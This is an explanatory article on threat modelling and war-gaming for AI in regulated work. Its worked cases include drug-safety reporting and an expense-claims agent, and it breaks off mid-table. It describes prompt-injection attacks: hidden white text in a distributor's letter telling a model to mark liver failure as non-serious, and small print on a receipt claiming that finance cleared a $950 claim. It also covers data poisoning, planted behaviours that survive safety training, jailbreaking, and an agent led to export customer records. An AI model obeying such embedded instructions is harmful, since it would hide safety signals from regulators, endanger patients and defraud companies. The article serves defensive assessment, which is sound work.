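# Threat modelling and war-gaming for assessing adversarial risk in AI-enabled regulated workflows

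## Threat models, war games and the workflows they examine

Threat modelling and war-gaming are methods for working out how someone could attack a system when no attack has yet come to light. A threat modeller goes through the system on paper and asks what an attacker could do at each step. In a war game, people play attacker and defender against each other. War-gaming comes from military planning and threat modelling from software security. Assessors now apply both to AI systems that do part of the work in drug-safety reporting, clinical care, payments and other fields where the law prescribes how the work must be done.

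Drug-safety reporting provides a simple example. Suppose a drug company receives a letter from a foreign distributor, whose income depends on sales of the company's drug, about a patient who suffered liver failure while taking it. A language model reads the letter, fills in a case form and marks whether the event was serious and whether the drug's label already lists it. The US rule, published online in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, requires the company to report an event that is both serious and unlisted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Now suppose the distributor has added a sentence in white type on the white page, instructing the model to mark the case as non-serious. If the model complies and nobody checks its mark, the company will not know that the 15-day deadline applies.

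The effect of misfiling a report depends on where the report came from. Domestic events that don't have to be reported within 15 days go into a periodic report, which is quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. A misfiled American case could therefore take about four months to reach the agency if the drug is new, and about fourteen months if it is older. Foreign marketing experience is exempt from the periodic report, apart from the 15-day cases, so the distributor's letter, once misfiled, would not go to the agency at all.

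### What makes a workflow regulated

A regulated workflow is a sequence of work steps for which law or binding rules fix the conduct, the records or the deadlines. The side-effect rule fixes all three. Besides setting the 15-day limit, it requires the company to have written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting side effects, and to keep its records, including raw data and correspondence, for ten years. A company that fails to comply can lose the drug's approval. In some fields, companies must also validate their software before use. For medical device makers, this means showing under a documented plan that the product meets the requirements of its intended use, as FDA explains in its February 2026 guidance on device cybersecurity.

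Regulation helps an attacker in two ways. First, the company cannot turn input away. A drug company must review side-effect information "from any source, foreign or domestic", according to eCFR, whereas an online shop can delete a strange email unread. If a model does the first reading, anyone who can post a letter can get text to the model. Second, defences change slowly. RAPS, a society of regulatory-affairs professionals, reports that FDA's list of device changes that may require a fresh submission includes new encryption or authentication algorithms, new connectivity features and a different update mechanism. Not every fix has to wait, but a team that has validated and documented a system has good reason to change it seldom, so an attacker who finds a weakness can expect it to last a while.

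Regulation also helps the defender. An investigator can go back through ten years of stored letters and find text hidden in white type. A company with written procedures already has a description of its workflow, which is the starting point for a threat model.

### The threat model and its parts

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could want, where they could enter a system, what they could do there and what would stop them. Much current practice organises the work around four questions, set out in Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024): what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did the job well. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, ask only whether the job was "good enough". The weaker wording is more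 useful because nobody can list every attack and a team needs a point at which it can stop.

To answer the first question, the team draws the workflow and marks its assets, entry points and trust boundaries. An asset is anything worth protecting. The drug company's main asset is a correct mark on the form, which is easy to overlook because it is not a database or a password. According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, teams often under-protect abstract assets such as correctness and trust. An entry point is a place where material an attacker can influence enters the workflow. Here it is the mailbox.

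A trust boundary is a line where data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one, and language models make it hard to draw. Conventional software would treat the distributor's letter as data whatever it contained, and the boundary would lie where the mail system hands the letter over. A language model receives the company's instructions and the letter as one stream of text, so the boundary falls inside the prompt, the text given to the model. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary, and any place where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

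To answer the second question, the modeller describes the attacker's aims and abilities. The distributor wants the report to disappear. He can write anything in the letter, but he cannot log in to the company's system or retrain its model. Which attacks the team finds depends on these assumptions, so FDA recommends that device makers state them. In the agency's example, a maker should assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay data packets on it. Checklists also help here. The best known, STRIDE, sorts threats into six categories.

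The next step is to identify controls, the technical or human measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack. The company could strip hidden text from incoming documents. It could also have a person read every case that the model marks non-serious, which is more reliable but more expensive because people would again do much of the work that the model had saved them.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, follows a bank through the same sequence. The bank diagrams how transaction data flows into a fraud-detection model on a rented cloud server and places a trust boundary between that server and the cloud provider. It then adds checks on incoming data in case someone tries to corrupt the model's training data. It reviews the diagram every quarter, and after connecting a new set of transactions, it answers the fourth question by testing the checks against simulated attacks.

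### War games, tabletop exercises and red-team tests

The fourth question is the hardest to answer on paper. A team that missed an entry point when it drew the workflow will probably miss it again when it reviews the drawing. Assessors therefore also stage attacks. They have several methods for this, and practitioners use the names of these methods loosely.

In a war game, people playing opposing sides make decisions that affect each other, and rules or umpires determine whether each move succeeds (adjudication). In a tabletop exercise, participants say how they would respond to a scripted incident, usually with no live opponent. In a red-team test, authorised attackers (the red team) attack the real system or a working copy of it, and the defenders are called the blue team.

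| | Live opponent | System really attacked | Who judges the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| War game | Yes | Usually not | Rules or umpires |
| Tabletop exercise | Usually not | No | The participants, often with a facilitator |
| Red-team test | Yes | Yes | Testers record what the system did |

Each would treat the distributor's letter differently. At a tabletop exercise, the company's safety physician, lawyer and IT manager might learn from the script that forty cases marked non-serious contained hidden text, and would have to say how they would find the rest and whom they would notify. They would practise the response but would not find out whether hidden text fools the model, because that is a premise of the script. ISACA suggests starting such an exercise from a real breach in the organisation's own industry and asking where the organisation would have been exposed, and whether it would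 have detected and contained the attack. This is sound advice for ransomware, but someone has to invent the breach if no company in the industry has reported an attack on its AI.

A war game adds an opponent who adapts. Once the blue side announces a filter for white text, the red player can move the instruction into a scanned image or a second letter. The weak point is adjudication, because both sides will draw the wrong conclusion if the umpire wrongly believes that the filter catches scanned text. In a red-team test, the testers send the letter and see what the model marks, but the result holds only for one system on one date. In regulated work, a fictitious liver failure that reaches the agency is also a false safety report, so the testers need a copy of the system or a reliable way to remove their cases.

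### Four classes of attack on the AI component

An attack class is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST.

The distributor's white type is a prompt injection, which is text or other input that a language model treats as an instruction although it arrived as data. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that puts database commands into an input meant for ordinary data. The attacker in a direct injection is the model's user, while the attacker in an indirect injection only controls something that the model will read. Indirect injection is therefore more relevant to workflows that rely on outside documents.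 *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example, in which instructions hidden in imported clinical notes could steer the system that drafts the hospital's own records.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. For instance, if a bank retrains its fraud model on recent transactions, a fraudster might run harmless-looking transfers through a set of accounts for months so that the model learns to let the pattern pass. The fraudster doesn't need to change the labels marking which transfers were honest. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and consider it a realistic assumption wherever someone other than the attacker does the labelling. They also distinguish poisoning that degrades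 a model's overall performance, which ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal, from poisoning that changes its behaviour only on chosen cases or when a trigger is present. The second kind is a particular problem for regulated work because validation that measures average performance can pass a model that fails only on the few cases the attacker cares about.

In an attack with adversarial examples, also called evasion, the attacker crafts an input that the model misjudges, without changing the model itself. There are confirmed incidents of evasion, meaning deliberate attacks on a system in real use that the victim, an investigator or an authority has documented. In the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me, which several US state agencies used for unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.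 US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get forged driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues recount both episodes and also describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, in which attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Academic work on evasion concentrates on mathematically optimised inputs, but a threat model limited to those will miss simpler methods such as wearing a wig.

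Supply-chain compromise reaches the organisation through a component it obtains from others, such as a pretrained model, a dataset or a plug-in. A hospital might download an open model whose parameters someone has altered so that it gives wrong advice about one drug. Goh and colleagues point out that privacy rules often push hospitals towards such models, because running a model on the hospital's own machines keeps patient data in the building. Rules that protect patient data can therefore increase a hospital's exposure to this kind of attack. The hospital cannot count on removing the altered behaviour afterwards, since Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which planted behaviours survived the standard forms of safety training.

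### What the law asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a threat model for medical devices, but the law does not strictly require one. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required anyone seeking clearance or approval for a "cyber device" to show how the device meets cybersecurity requirements and to list its software components. The term covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the statute. The guidance recommends that the threat model cover the device and the system around it, from the supply chain through maintenance to decommissioning, and that the manufacturer explain its choice of method. The FDA also applies its general security objectives to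 devices containing AI.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places its security requirements on the AI system. The European Commission's *Article 15*, in the wording that preceded the 2026 amendment, requires high-risk systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The list does not name prompt injection, although a hidden instruction fits the description of an input designed to make the model err. The article does not mention threat models, but it is hard to see how a provider could choose measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" without something very like a threat model.

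As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. National Law Review reports that the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI for credit assessment and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The dates were moved partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared. Providers preparing for the cybersecurity duty have to work out for themselves what will satisfy it.

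### Reasoning without a frequency

Risk managers ordinarily multiply an event's severity by its frequency, but for deliberate attacks on AI in regulated workflows, data on frequency is missing. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), a survey of the field commissioned by the British government, presents 23 case studies, but these mix real attacks with proofs of concept, and the report names the scarcity of real cases as a limitation. The researchers also interviewed five client organisations, some of which did not know they were using AI. Organisations in that position cannot report attacks on it, which may partly explain the scarcity.

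A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If *n* comparable workflows each run for a year without an attack, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*. If defenders would notice only a share *d* of attacks, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). With 300 workflows and defenders who notice one attack in ten, a year without a report is still compatible with attacks on 10% of the workflows. Even ID.me's figure of 80,000 includes only the attempts that the service caught. The formula also assumes that attackers will go on behaving as they have, which they may not.

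ISACA and Microsoft disagree about how likelihood should affect priority. ISACA rates likelihood qualitatively alongside impact, but without data that rating amounts to informed opinion. Microsoft sets priority by impact alone and uses likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare failures and automation for frequent ones. It argues that a fault occurring once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. This argument carries less weight for a drug company that reads a few hundred letters a day. A better reason for the company to distrust low odds is that an attacker does not choose inputs at random, and once the distributor has found the one letter in a million that works, it will send that letter.

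FDA goes furthest and holds that historical data and modelling cannot quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident. It asks device makers to assess exploitability, meaning whether someone could make use of a weakness, and to assume the worst case or justify a milder one. The assessor then considers feasibility, meaning whether an attack can work against the controls in place, instead of likelihood, meaning how often people will try it and succeed. Where nobody has run a test, even feasibility is partly a matter of judgement, and the assessor relies on structural plausibility. This is the judgement that a workflow's design leaves an attacker a usable path to harm, made without evidence that anyone has taken it. Assessors can make this judgement by explicit rules or by feel. In the drug company's case it rests on three facts: an outsider's text reaches the model, the model's mark determines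 whether the company considers the 15-day duty, and nobody rereads the cases marked non-serious. An assessor can check all three in the company's procedures without knowing whether any distributor has ever tried the attack.

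## An expense-claims agent: threat modelling step by step

Employee expense claims make a good exercise in threat modelling because the workflow is short and ends in a payment. Tax and bookkeeping rules also apply, since a company has to keep evidence of what it reimbursed. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has used the example in two documents about AI agents. These agents are language models that can operate other software and carry out several steps without a person directing each one. *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents, contains a short threat model of an expense agent. The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the catalogue to systems in which several agents work together, and includes the expense agent as one of three cases. MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, part of an online playbook based on the guide, presents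 the three cases as plausible scenarios, not real incidents.

Suppose a company of 2,000 employees runs such an agent. The company requires a receipt for any expense over $25 and lets the agent approve claims under $1,000 without asking a person. A reviewer checks 5% of the decisions afterwards.

### Drawing the data flow

An employee uploads a form and a photograph or PDF of a receipt. The agent reads both, extracts the merchant, date and amount, and searches a database for passages of the expense policy that resemble the claim. It then approves the claim, rejects it or refers it to a person. To approve a claim, the agent calls the finance system through a service account (a login for a program), and the finance system pays the claim. The agent logs each decision. It also keeps notes on earlier claims and searches them together with the policy.

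Threat modellers usually draw this as a data-flow diagram, with shapes for people, programs and data stores, arrows for the data moving between them, and dashed lines for trust boundaries. A table can hold the same information.

| Element | Role | Who can influence it | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Uploads the form and receipt | The employee, and the merchant who issued the receipt | At the upload page |
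| Agent | Reads the claim and decides | Anyone whose text it reads | Inside the prompt, where the receipt meets the company's instructions |
| Policy database | Supplies the rules | Finance staff who edit the policy | Between a draft and the published policy |
| Agent's notes | Supply details of earlier claims | Every employee who has filed a claim | Where notes and policy passages mix in the search results |
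| Finance system | Pays approved claims | The agent, and anyone who has its credentials | Between the agent and the finance system |
| Log | Records decisions for the reviewer | The agent and system administrators | Between the agent and the log store |

The receipt is the obvious entry point, and people outside the company can use it. A merchant gains little from a false reimbursement but might want the company's data. In one of OWASP's examples, a malformed invoice leads the expense agent to export customer records and email them to the attacker with a tool it is allowed to use.

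The notes are easier to miss, even though they carry text from one employee's claim into the decision on another's. A designer who added them to reduce the agent's work might never have drawn them as a separate store. Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it really operates, because design documents simplify it. It also reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

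Labelling such a diagram by trust level is common, but it can hide the problem. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a chapter of a book on AI security, divides a typical system into a low-trust zone for users, a medium-trust zone for the interface that receives their requests, and a high-trust zone for the model and databases. These zones help a team decide who may log in to what, but they are less helpful for deciding which text to trust, because the expense agent's model would be in the high-trust zone while reading text from the low-trust one.

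### One threat for each STRIDE category

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999, according to an Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece on threat modelling for AI. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst goes through the diagram and asks which of the six could happen at each element. All six can apply to a program such as the agent, but elevation of privilege does not apply to a database of policy passages. The following examples show one threat from each category, each at a different element.

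| Category | Element | Threat | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Employee | Someone logs in as a colleague, changes the bank details and files a claim | Confirm new bank details by telephone |
| Tampering (altering data or code) | Policy database | Someone with editing rights raises the meal limit for a week | Have a second person approve each change |
| Repudiation (making an action deniable) | Log | An attacker deletes the entries for a few approvals | Use a log store that permits no deletions |
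| Information disclosure | Agent's notes | The agent's reply to one employee mentions another's medical travel | Keep separate notes for each employee |
| Denial of service | Agent | Someone files thousands of tiny claims, so genuine ones wait | Limit the number of claims per employee per day |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have) | Finance system | Someone finds the agent's credentials in a code repository and approves their own claims | Keep credentials out of code and limit what the account may approve |

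The playbook's findings for the expense agent include leaked credentials and selective deletion of log entries. Selective deletion is harder to notice than an empty log, because the remaining entries still look like a complete audit trail.

Most of the threats in this table would also have applied to an expense system twenty years ago. They still belong in the threat model because a thief who has the service account's password doesn't need to know anything about language models. But none of the six threats depends on what the agent does with the text on a receipt.

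### Receipts that contain instructions

Suppose an employee uploads a receipt with small print addressed to the agent, stating that the finance department has already cleared the claim. She has logged in under her own name, so there is no spoofing. Nobody has altered the file since she uploaded it. The log records the approval correctly, and the agent has permission to approve a claim of that size.

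Elevation of privilege is the closest STRIDE category, because the employee has in effect made a decision that belonged to the finance department. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own, greater rights to do something for a user who lacks them. OWASP warns that agents are prone to this when they cannot distinguish a user's legitimate request from an injected instruction. STRIDE therefore has a category for the result, but no question that would lead an analyst to the cause, such as whether the model might treat a given piece of text as an instruction. An analyst who doesn't already know about prompt injection may look at the arrow from the receipt to the agent, see data going where it should, and not investigate further.

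The control is also harder to specify than for older attacks. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from commands. Infosecurity Magazine's article argues that prompt injection exploits what language models are designed to do, so complete protection is unlikely and defenders can offer only statistical assurance. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider reports from his work as a security architect that teams applying STRIDE to agents find familiar threats but miss attacks that take several steps and depend on what the agent has stored.

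### The seven layers of MAESTRO

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) to fill this gap. The analyst divides the system into seven layers, examines each one, and then looks for attacks that pass from layer to layer.

| Layer | In the expense workflow | Example of a threat or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The model that reads and decides | The same receipt passes on one attempt and fails on another |
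| Data operations | Policy database and notes | The search returns an outdated rule |
| Agent framework | Code that runs the steps in order | The agent goes from gathering data to approval and skips validation |
| Deployment infrastructure | Servers and service account | Credentials leak through a code repository |
| Evaluation and observability | Log and sample review | An attacker deletes selected entries |
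| Security and compliance | Spending limits and access rules | A new employee receives too high a limit |
| Agent ecosystem | People and other systems around the agent | Reviewers receive so many requests that they stop reading them |

Some of these are faults that occur without an attacker, but they belong in the threat model because an employee who notices one can profit from it. For example, an inconsistent model may approve a claim it previously rejected. If the agent wrongly approves a bad claim with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 5%, an employee who submits the same claim twenty times has a 64% chance of success. A few lines of ordinary code that reject duplicate claims would remove most of this advantage.

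An employee can also exploit the data layer. The search finds policy passages and old claims by similarity of meaning, so the employee can word a claim to bring up favourable ones. Elevate's *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a consultancy's summary of the OWASP guide, gives the example of an overpriced "business development lunch" whose description resembles extravagant meals that the company once approved by mistake. A filter for prompt injection would not catch this, because the employee has given the agent no instructions.

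MAESTRO helps an analyst decide where to look for threats, but someone who has never heard of prompt injection will not discover it by listing "foundation model" as a place to look. The article in Infosecurity Magazine therefore uses MAESTRO to establish what the team is working on, and relies on catalogues such as OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, to identify what can go wrong. OWASP's catalogue lists the confusion of data with instructions under "intent breaking and goal manipulation". Its expense example is an instruction in a submitted document that makes the agent approve high-value transactions without verification.

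Analysts also need to drop catalogue entries that do not apply to their system. OWASP lists nine threats to its expense agent, but three of its examples depend on other agents: a separate logging agent, messages between agents, and a compromised human-resources agent that grants fraudulent salary increases. None can occur in that form in a company that runs the expense agent alone. The MAESTRO playbook likewise lets analysts of single-agent systems set aside attacks on communication between agents. Analysts who copy threat numbers from these documents should also record the version. T16 is inconsistent model output in the playbook but abuse of communication protocols in OWASP's December 2025 catalogue, and MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* warns that its numbers above T15 are not official.

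### Threats that cross layers

The playbook's main example of a cross-layer threat begins with a model error rather than an attacker. In MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, the expense agent's model invents a rule that claims under $1,000 need no receipt, and the agent stores the rule in its notes. Later an employee claims $950 without a receipt, and the agent looks up the policy. The search returns the invented rule because its wording is close to the question, so the agent approves the claim and the finance system pays it.

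The error is hard to catch by testing. In the playbook's example, the same prompt might produce the correct rule 99 times and the invented one once. At that rate, a tester who ran the prompt 100 times would still have a 37% chance of never seeing the error.

An attacker could start the chain on purpose by putting a sentence that reads like company policy into a claim. If the agent copies that sentence into its notes, the sentence may affect other employees' claims long after the attacker's own claim has gone through. OWASP describes a slower version against an agent that adapts to past cases, in which someone keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims until the agent begins to approve them as normal.

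According to the playbook, no review of a single layer would find the whole chain. A model specialist would note that models invent things, and a data specialist would protect the database from outsiders but overlook that the agent itself writes to it. Someone checking the agent framework would see a correct call to the approval tool. This probably underestimates the data specialist, who only has to ask who can write to each store. The data-flow table already shows that the notes mix with the policy. But large companies often give these reviews to different teams, so someone has to be responsible for following the data from one team's area into the next.

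### Following one receipt to payment

Suppose the employee's dinner cost $95. She changes the amount on the receipt to $950 and adds the line stating that finance has cleared the claim.

The company can convert each file into an image at upload and read only what a person would see. This removes hidden text but not her small print, which is visible.

The company has a better chance of stopping the instruction during extraction. It can use one model call to read the receipt and let that call return only a merchant, a date, an amount and a currency. Ordinary code then rejects anything that doesn't fit. A date field can't hold an instruction, and the code can check the merchant's name against a list. The model that decides on the claim never sees the small print, so the instruction doesn't reach it, although the false amount still does. The company loses this protection if it gives the deciding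 model the whole receipt, perhaps because the extra detail helps with unusual claims.

At the policy lookup, the agent should search only documents that the finance department has published. That would keep the employee's sentence, and any rule the model had invented, out of the policy results.

At the decision step, a program outside the model can compare the claim with the meal limit and the company's credit-card records. The card record would show $95, and the program would stop the claim whatever the model had concluded. Many designers would add a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in receipts. This may help, but MAESTRO's playbook recommends that no preventive control depend on the model's compliance.

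The finance system can apply its own limits to whatever the agent sends, such as a monthly maximum for each employee. It can also require a person to approve anything above a certain amount. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions, and a reimbursement to a known employee is easier to reverse than most payments.

After payment, the reviewer is the only remaining check. With a 5% sample, one false claim has a 5% chance of selection. If the employee repeats the trick every month for a year, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of the twelve claims is 46%. If the reviewer then checks only the agent's explanation, they will read that finance had cleared the dinner. To find the fraud, the reviewer has to open the receipt and compare it with another record.

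The card check would also stop ordinary receipt fraud, where an employee changes the amount without writing instructions to the agent. A team that thinks only about prompt injection could filter out the small print and still pay the $950.

### Taint tracing in Singapore's guidance

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) recommends taint tracing, a related way of following data. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the CSA consulted in 2025 on guidance for securing AI agents and announced the final version on 17 June 2026. The measures are voluntary. In its comments on the draft, the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) welcomed the addition of taint tracing and the illustrated maps of workflows and their risks.

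Workflow mapping resembles the data-flow table above. In taint tracing, which comes from software security, an analyst marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, passes the mark to everything that depends on that data, and looks for places where a tainted value reaches a sensitive action. In the expense workflow, the receipt is tainted from the start, and the mark passes to the extracted fields, the prompt that contains them, the agent's decision and its call to the finance system. The analyst has found a path from an untrusted document to a payment and must now decide where the company can safely remove the mark.

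STRIDE requires the analyst to consider six kinds of harm at each element, including harm unrelated to receipts, such as a leaked password. Taint tracing covers less, but it would lead even an analyst who knew nothing about prompt injection to the malicious receipt. It also works well for the agent's notes. If a note based on a receipt keeps its taint mark, the analyst can see that a later decision depends on an earlier claimant's text. If the mark is lost when the agent saves the note, the text looks like company information when the agent reads it again.

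Language models make taint tracing harder to apply. In conventional code, an analyst can often show that one output depends on a certain input and another does not. With a language model, any word in the prompt may affect any part of the answer, so a cautious analyst has to mark the whole answer as tainted. In an agent that constantly reads outside documents, nearly everything is soon marked, and the mark is then of little use. The analyst's important decision is then what counts as cleaning. Forcing the amount into a number field removes any instruction but doesn't show that the amount is true, whereas matching it with the card record does both. AmChamSG asked CSA for more specific guidance on taint tracing, which is understandable because most of the difficulty is in choices like these.

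### Ranking the threats

A team that has found seven threats must decide which to address first. A common method is to rate each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. In the invented ratings below, analysts A and B disagree only about the malicious receipt.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction in a receipt (analyst B)** | 4 | 4 | 16 |
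| Leaked service-account credentials | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Flood of tiny claims | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Altered policy text | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Claim from a colleague's account | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Disclosure of another employee's claim | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Deleted log entries | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Instruction in a receipt (analyst A)** | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Analyst A ranks the receipt last of the seven threats because an employee who tries it has to attach her own name to the evidence, nobody has reported a case at a similar company, and she can gain at most just under $1,000 from one claim. Analyst B ranks it first because all 2,000 employees can try it with almost no effort, and a colleague can reuse wording that works. B also counts the loss over a year. One employee who claims an extra $950 every month costs the company $11,400, and twenty cost it $228,000.

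Neither analyst has made a mistake. They disagree about how far the risk of being caught deters people, a factual question the company can't yet answer. They also use different units: A rates the impact of a single claim, and B rates the impact of a year's claims. If A adopted B's unit and kept the low likelihood, A's product for the receipt would rise from 4 to 8, level with the altered policy text. Microsoft's approach of setting priority by impact alone would remove the disagreement about likelihood but not the one about units, so the receipt would still be joint last for A and joint third for B.

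OWASP is developing a scoring system, drawing on MAESTRO's layers, for the risks of AI agents. A common scale would make scores easier to compare, but analysts would still have to agree on whether to score a threat over one claim or a year of claims. They should at least write the unit and the assumed attacker next to each score, so that a colleague can see why a threat ranks where it does.

They could also ask whether the difference affects what the company should do. Checking claims against card records is cheap and worthwhile under either score, though it won't cover cash purchases. Paying someone to read every claim under $1,000 makes sense only if B is closer to the truth.

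## Drug-safety monitoring: nine attack classes on three stages

A drug company that receives a report of liver failure often has no other record to check it against, whereas a finance department can compare an expense claim with a credit-card record. A single report also seldom settles whether the drug was to blame. Drug-safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, therefore relies on counting many reports of uneven quality. Someone who can change the counts can hide a dangerous side effect or make a nonexistent one appear real.

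Poojary's (2026) preprint, *The Silent Risk*, applies threat modelling to drug-safety monitoring and places nine attack classes on three stages: intake, signal detection and regulatory submission. Poojary assesses the scenarios for structural plausibility and presents none of them as a confirmed incident. The main concern is an attack on a model's judgement. The model could classify a serious case as non-serious or miss a pattern of harm, while every case record stays in place and the system's performance figures look normal.

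### From a letter to a safety signal

During intake, a company collects reports from patients, doctors, journals and sometimes social media. Each case then goes through triage, data entry, quality review and medical assessment, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by regulators, companies and academics working under the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS).

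Staff translate the reporter's words into a standard term from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that companies and regulators share, so that "his liver packed up" and "hepatic failure" count as the same event. They also decide whether the event was serious, which the rules define by outcomes such as death, hospitalisation or lasting disability. The term determines where the case appears in the statistics, while the seriousness mark affects how soon the regulator hears of it. An attacker could target either one alone.

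A signal is evidence that a drug may have an unknown side effect, or that a known one is more common than people thought. Software searches the database and raises an alert when a drug has unusually many reports of an event. Specialists decide which alerts deserve attention and investigate those, if possible with independent data such as clinical trials. A false alert wastes effort and may frighten patients, but somebody at least examines it, which cannot happen when the software fails to raise an alert.

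Companies submit cases by the 15-day and periodic deadlines described earlier. Since 1 October 2026, FDA has required those using its electronic gateway to send cases in E2B(R3), an international data format. A format check can confirm that a case contains a valid term, but not that "liver enzymes increased" was the right term for what the reporter wrote.

### Where AI is in use

The volume of reports is a large part of the reason for automating drug-safety monitoring. FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which covered products from drugs to animal food. In 2026 it began merging the databases into one platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System.

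Automated signal detection dates from the late 1990s, and some organisations have used software to find duplicate reports since at least the 2010s. CIOMS lists systems in routine use that assign standard codes to drug names in the World Health Organization's global database (VigiBase), sort incoming reports at Sweden's medicines agency, and screen journals for the Dutch monitoring centre. Language models are newer, and early projects include summarising case narratives, writing database queries and drafting letters asking reporters for more detail. Much of this research has not gone beyond experiments and pilots.

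The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) describes what drug companies told the agency in meetings during 2025. They use or are exploring AI for extracting information from reports, assigning MedDRA terms, translation, writing narratives and medical review. Because the report says "used or explored", it is unclear how many of these systems handle real cases.

Regulators have AI tools too. EMA lists screening journals for side effects and triage in drug-safety work among the uses for tools in the European network. FDA's new platform has AI-based tools for redaction and digitisation. An attacker's text may therefore be processed by a model at the regulator as well as at the company.

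An outside assessor has little information or guidance to work from. CIOMS notes that companies may rely largely on vendor software with no public description of how it works. EMA has not yet published its guidance on AI in drug-safety monitoring, which is due under a work plan for 2026 to 2028.

### Five further attack classes

Four of Poojary's nine attack classes are prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and adversarial examples, which here include images as well as text.

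In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many inputs, records its answers and trains a copy on them. The distributor who hid an instruction in his letter could then try hundreds of versions of the instruction on the copy and post only one that worked. But he would need to see the model's answers to train the copy, and a company that only acknowledges his letters gives him almost nothing to train on.

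Context-window manipulation exploits the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. It requires no instructions to the model and no forged documents. An attacker might attach 400 pages of old hospital records to a report so that the software cuts off the liver results at the end. Even if all the pages fit, the model may give too little weight to one line among thousands.

Poojary counts model inversion and membership inference, both attacks on privacy, as one class. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct parts of its training data, such as a patient's details. In membership inference, the attacker only finds out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Even that can reveal a diagnosis, for example if a company trained the model on side-effect reports for an HIV drug.

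In jailbreaking, a model's user tries to get round its safeguards, for example through role-play, hypothetical framing or unusual phrasing. Goh and colleagues treat it as related to prompt injection but distinct. In a system that only employees can use, the jailbreaker is an employee, who might ask a writing assistant for a periodic report that plays down deaths, claiming it is for a training exercise.

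Denial of service means using up a system's capacity so that legitimate work has to wait. Suppose a company can process 400 reports a day and normally receives 300, and then someone submits 6,000 false ones overnight. If the company works in order of arrival, the next genuine report waits 15 days, which is the whole period allowed for an urgent case. Clearing the backlog takes 60 days, because the company has spare capacity for only 100 reports a day and is not allowed to delete any without reading them. It could process apparently serious cases first, but the attacker can make the false reports look serious.

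### Placing the classes on the workflow

Poojary's abstract lists the attack classes, the stages and some possible harms, but does not match them to each other. In the table below, only the first column comes from Poojary. The cells in italics are inferences from the workflow.

| Attack class | Entry point | Stage | Harm | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | *A letter, email or article that a model reads* | *Intake* | *The model marks a serious case as non-serious* | *A person compares the mark with the original document* |
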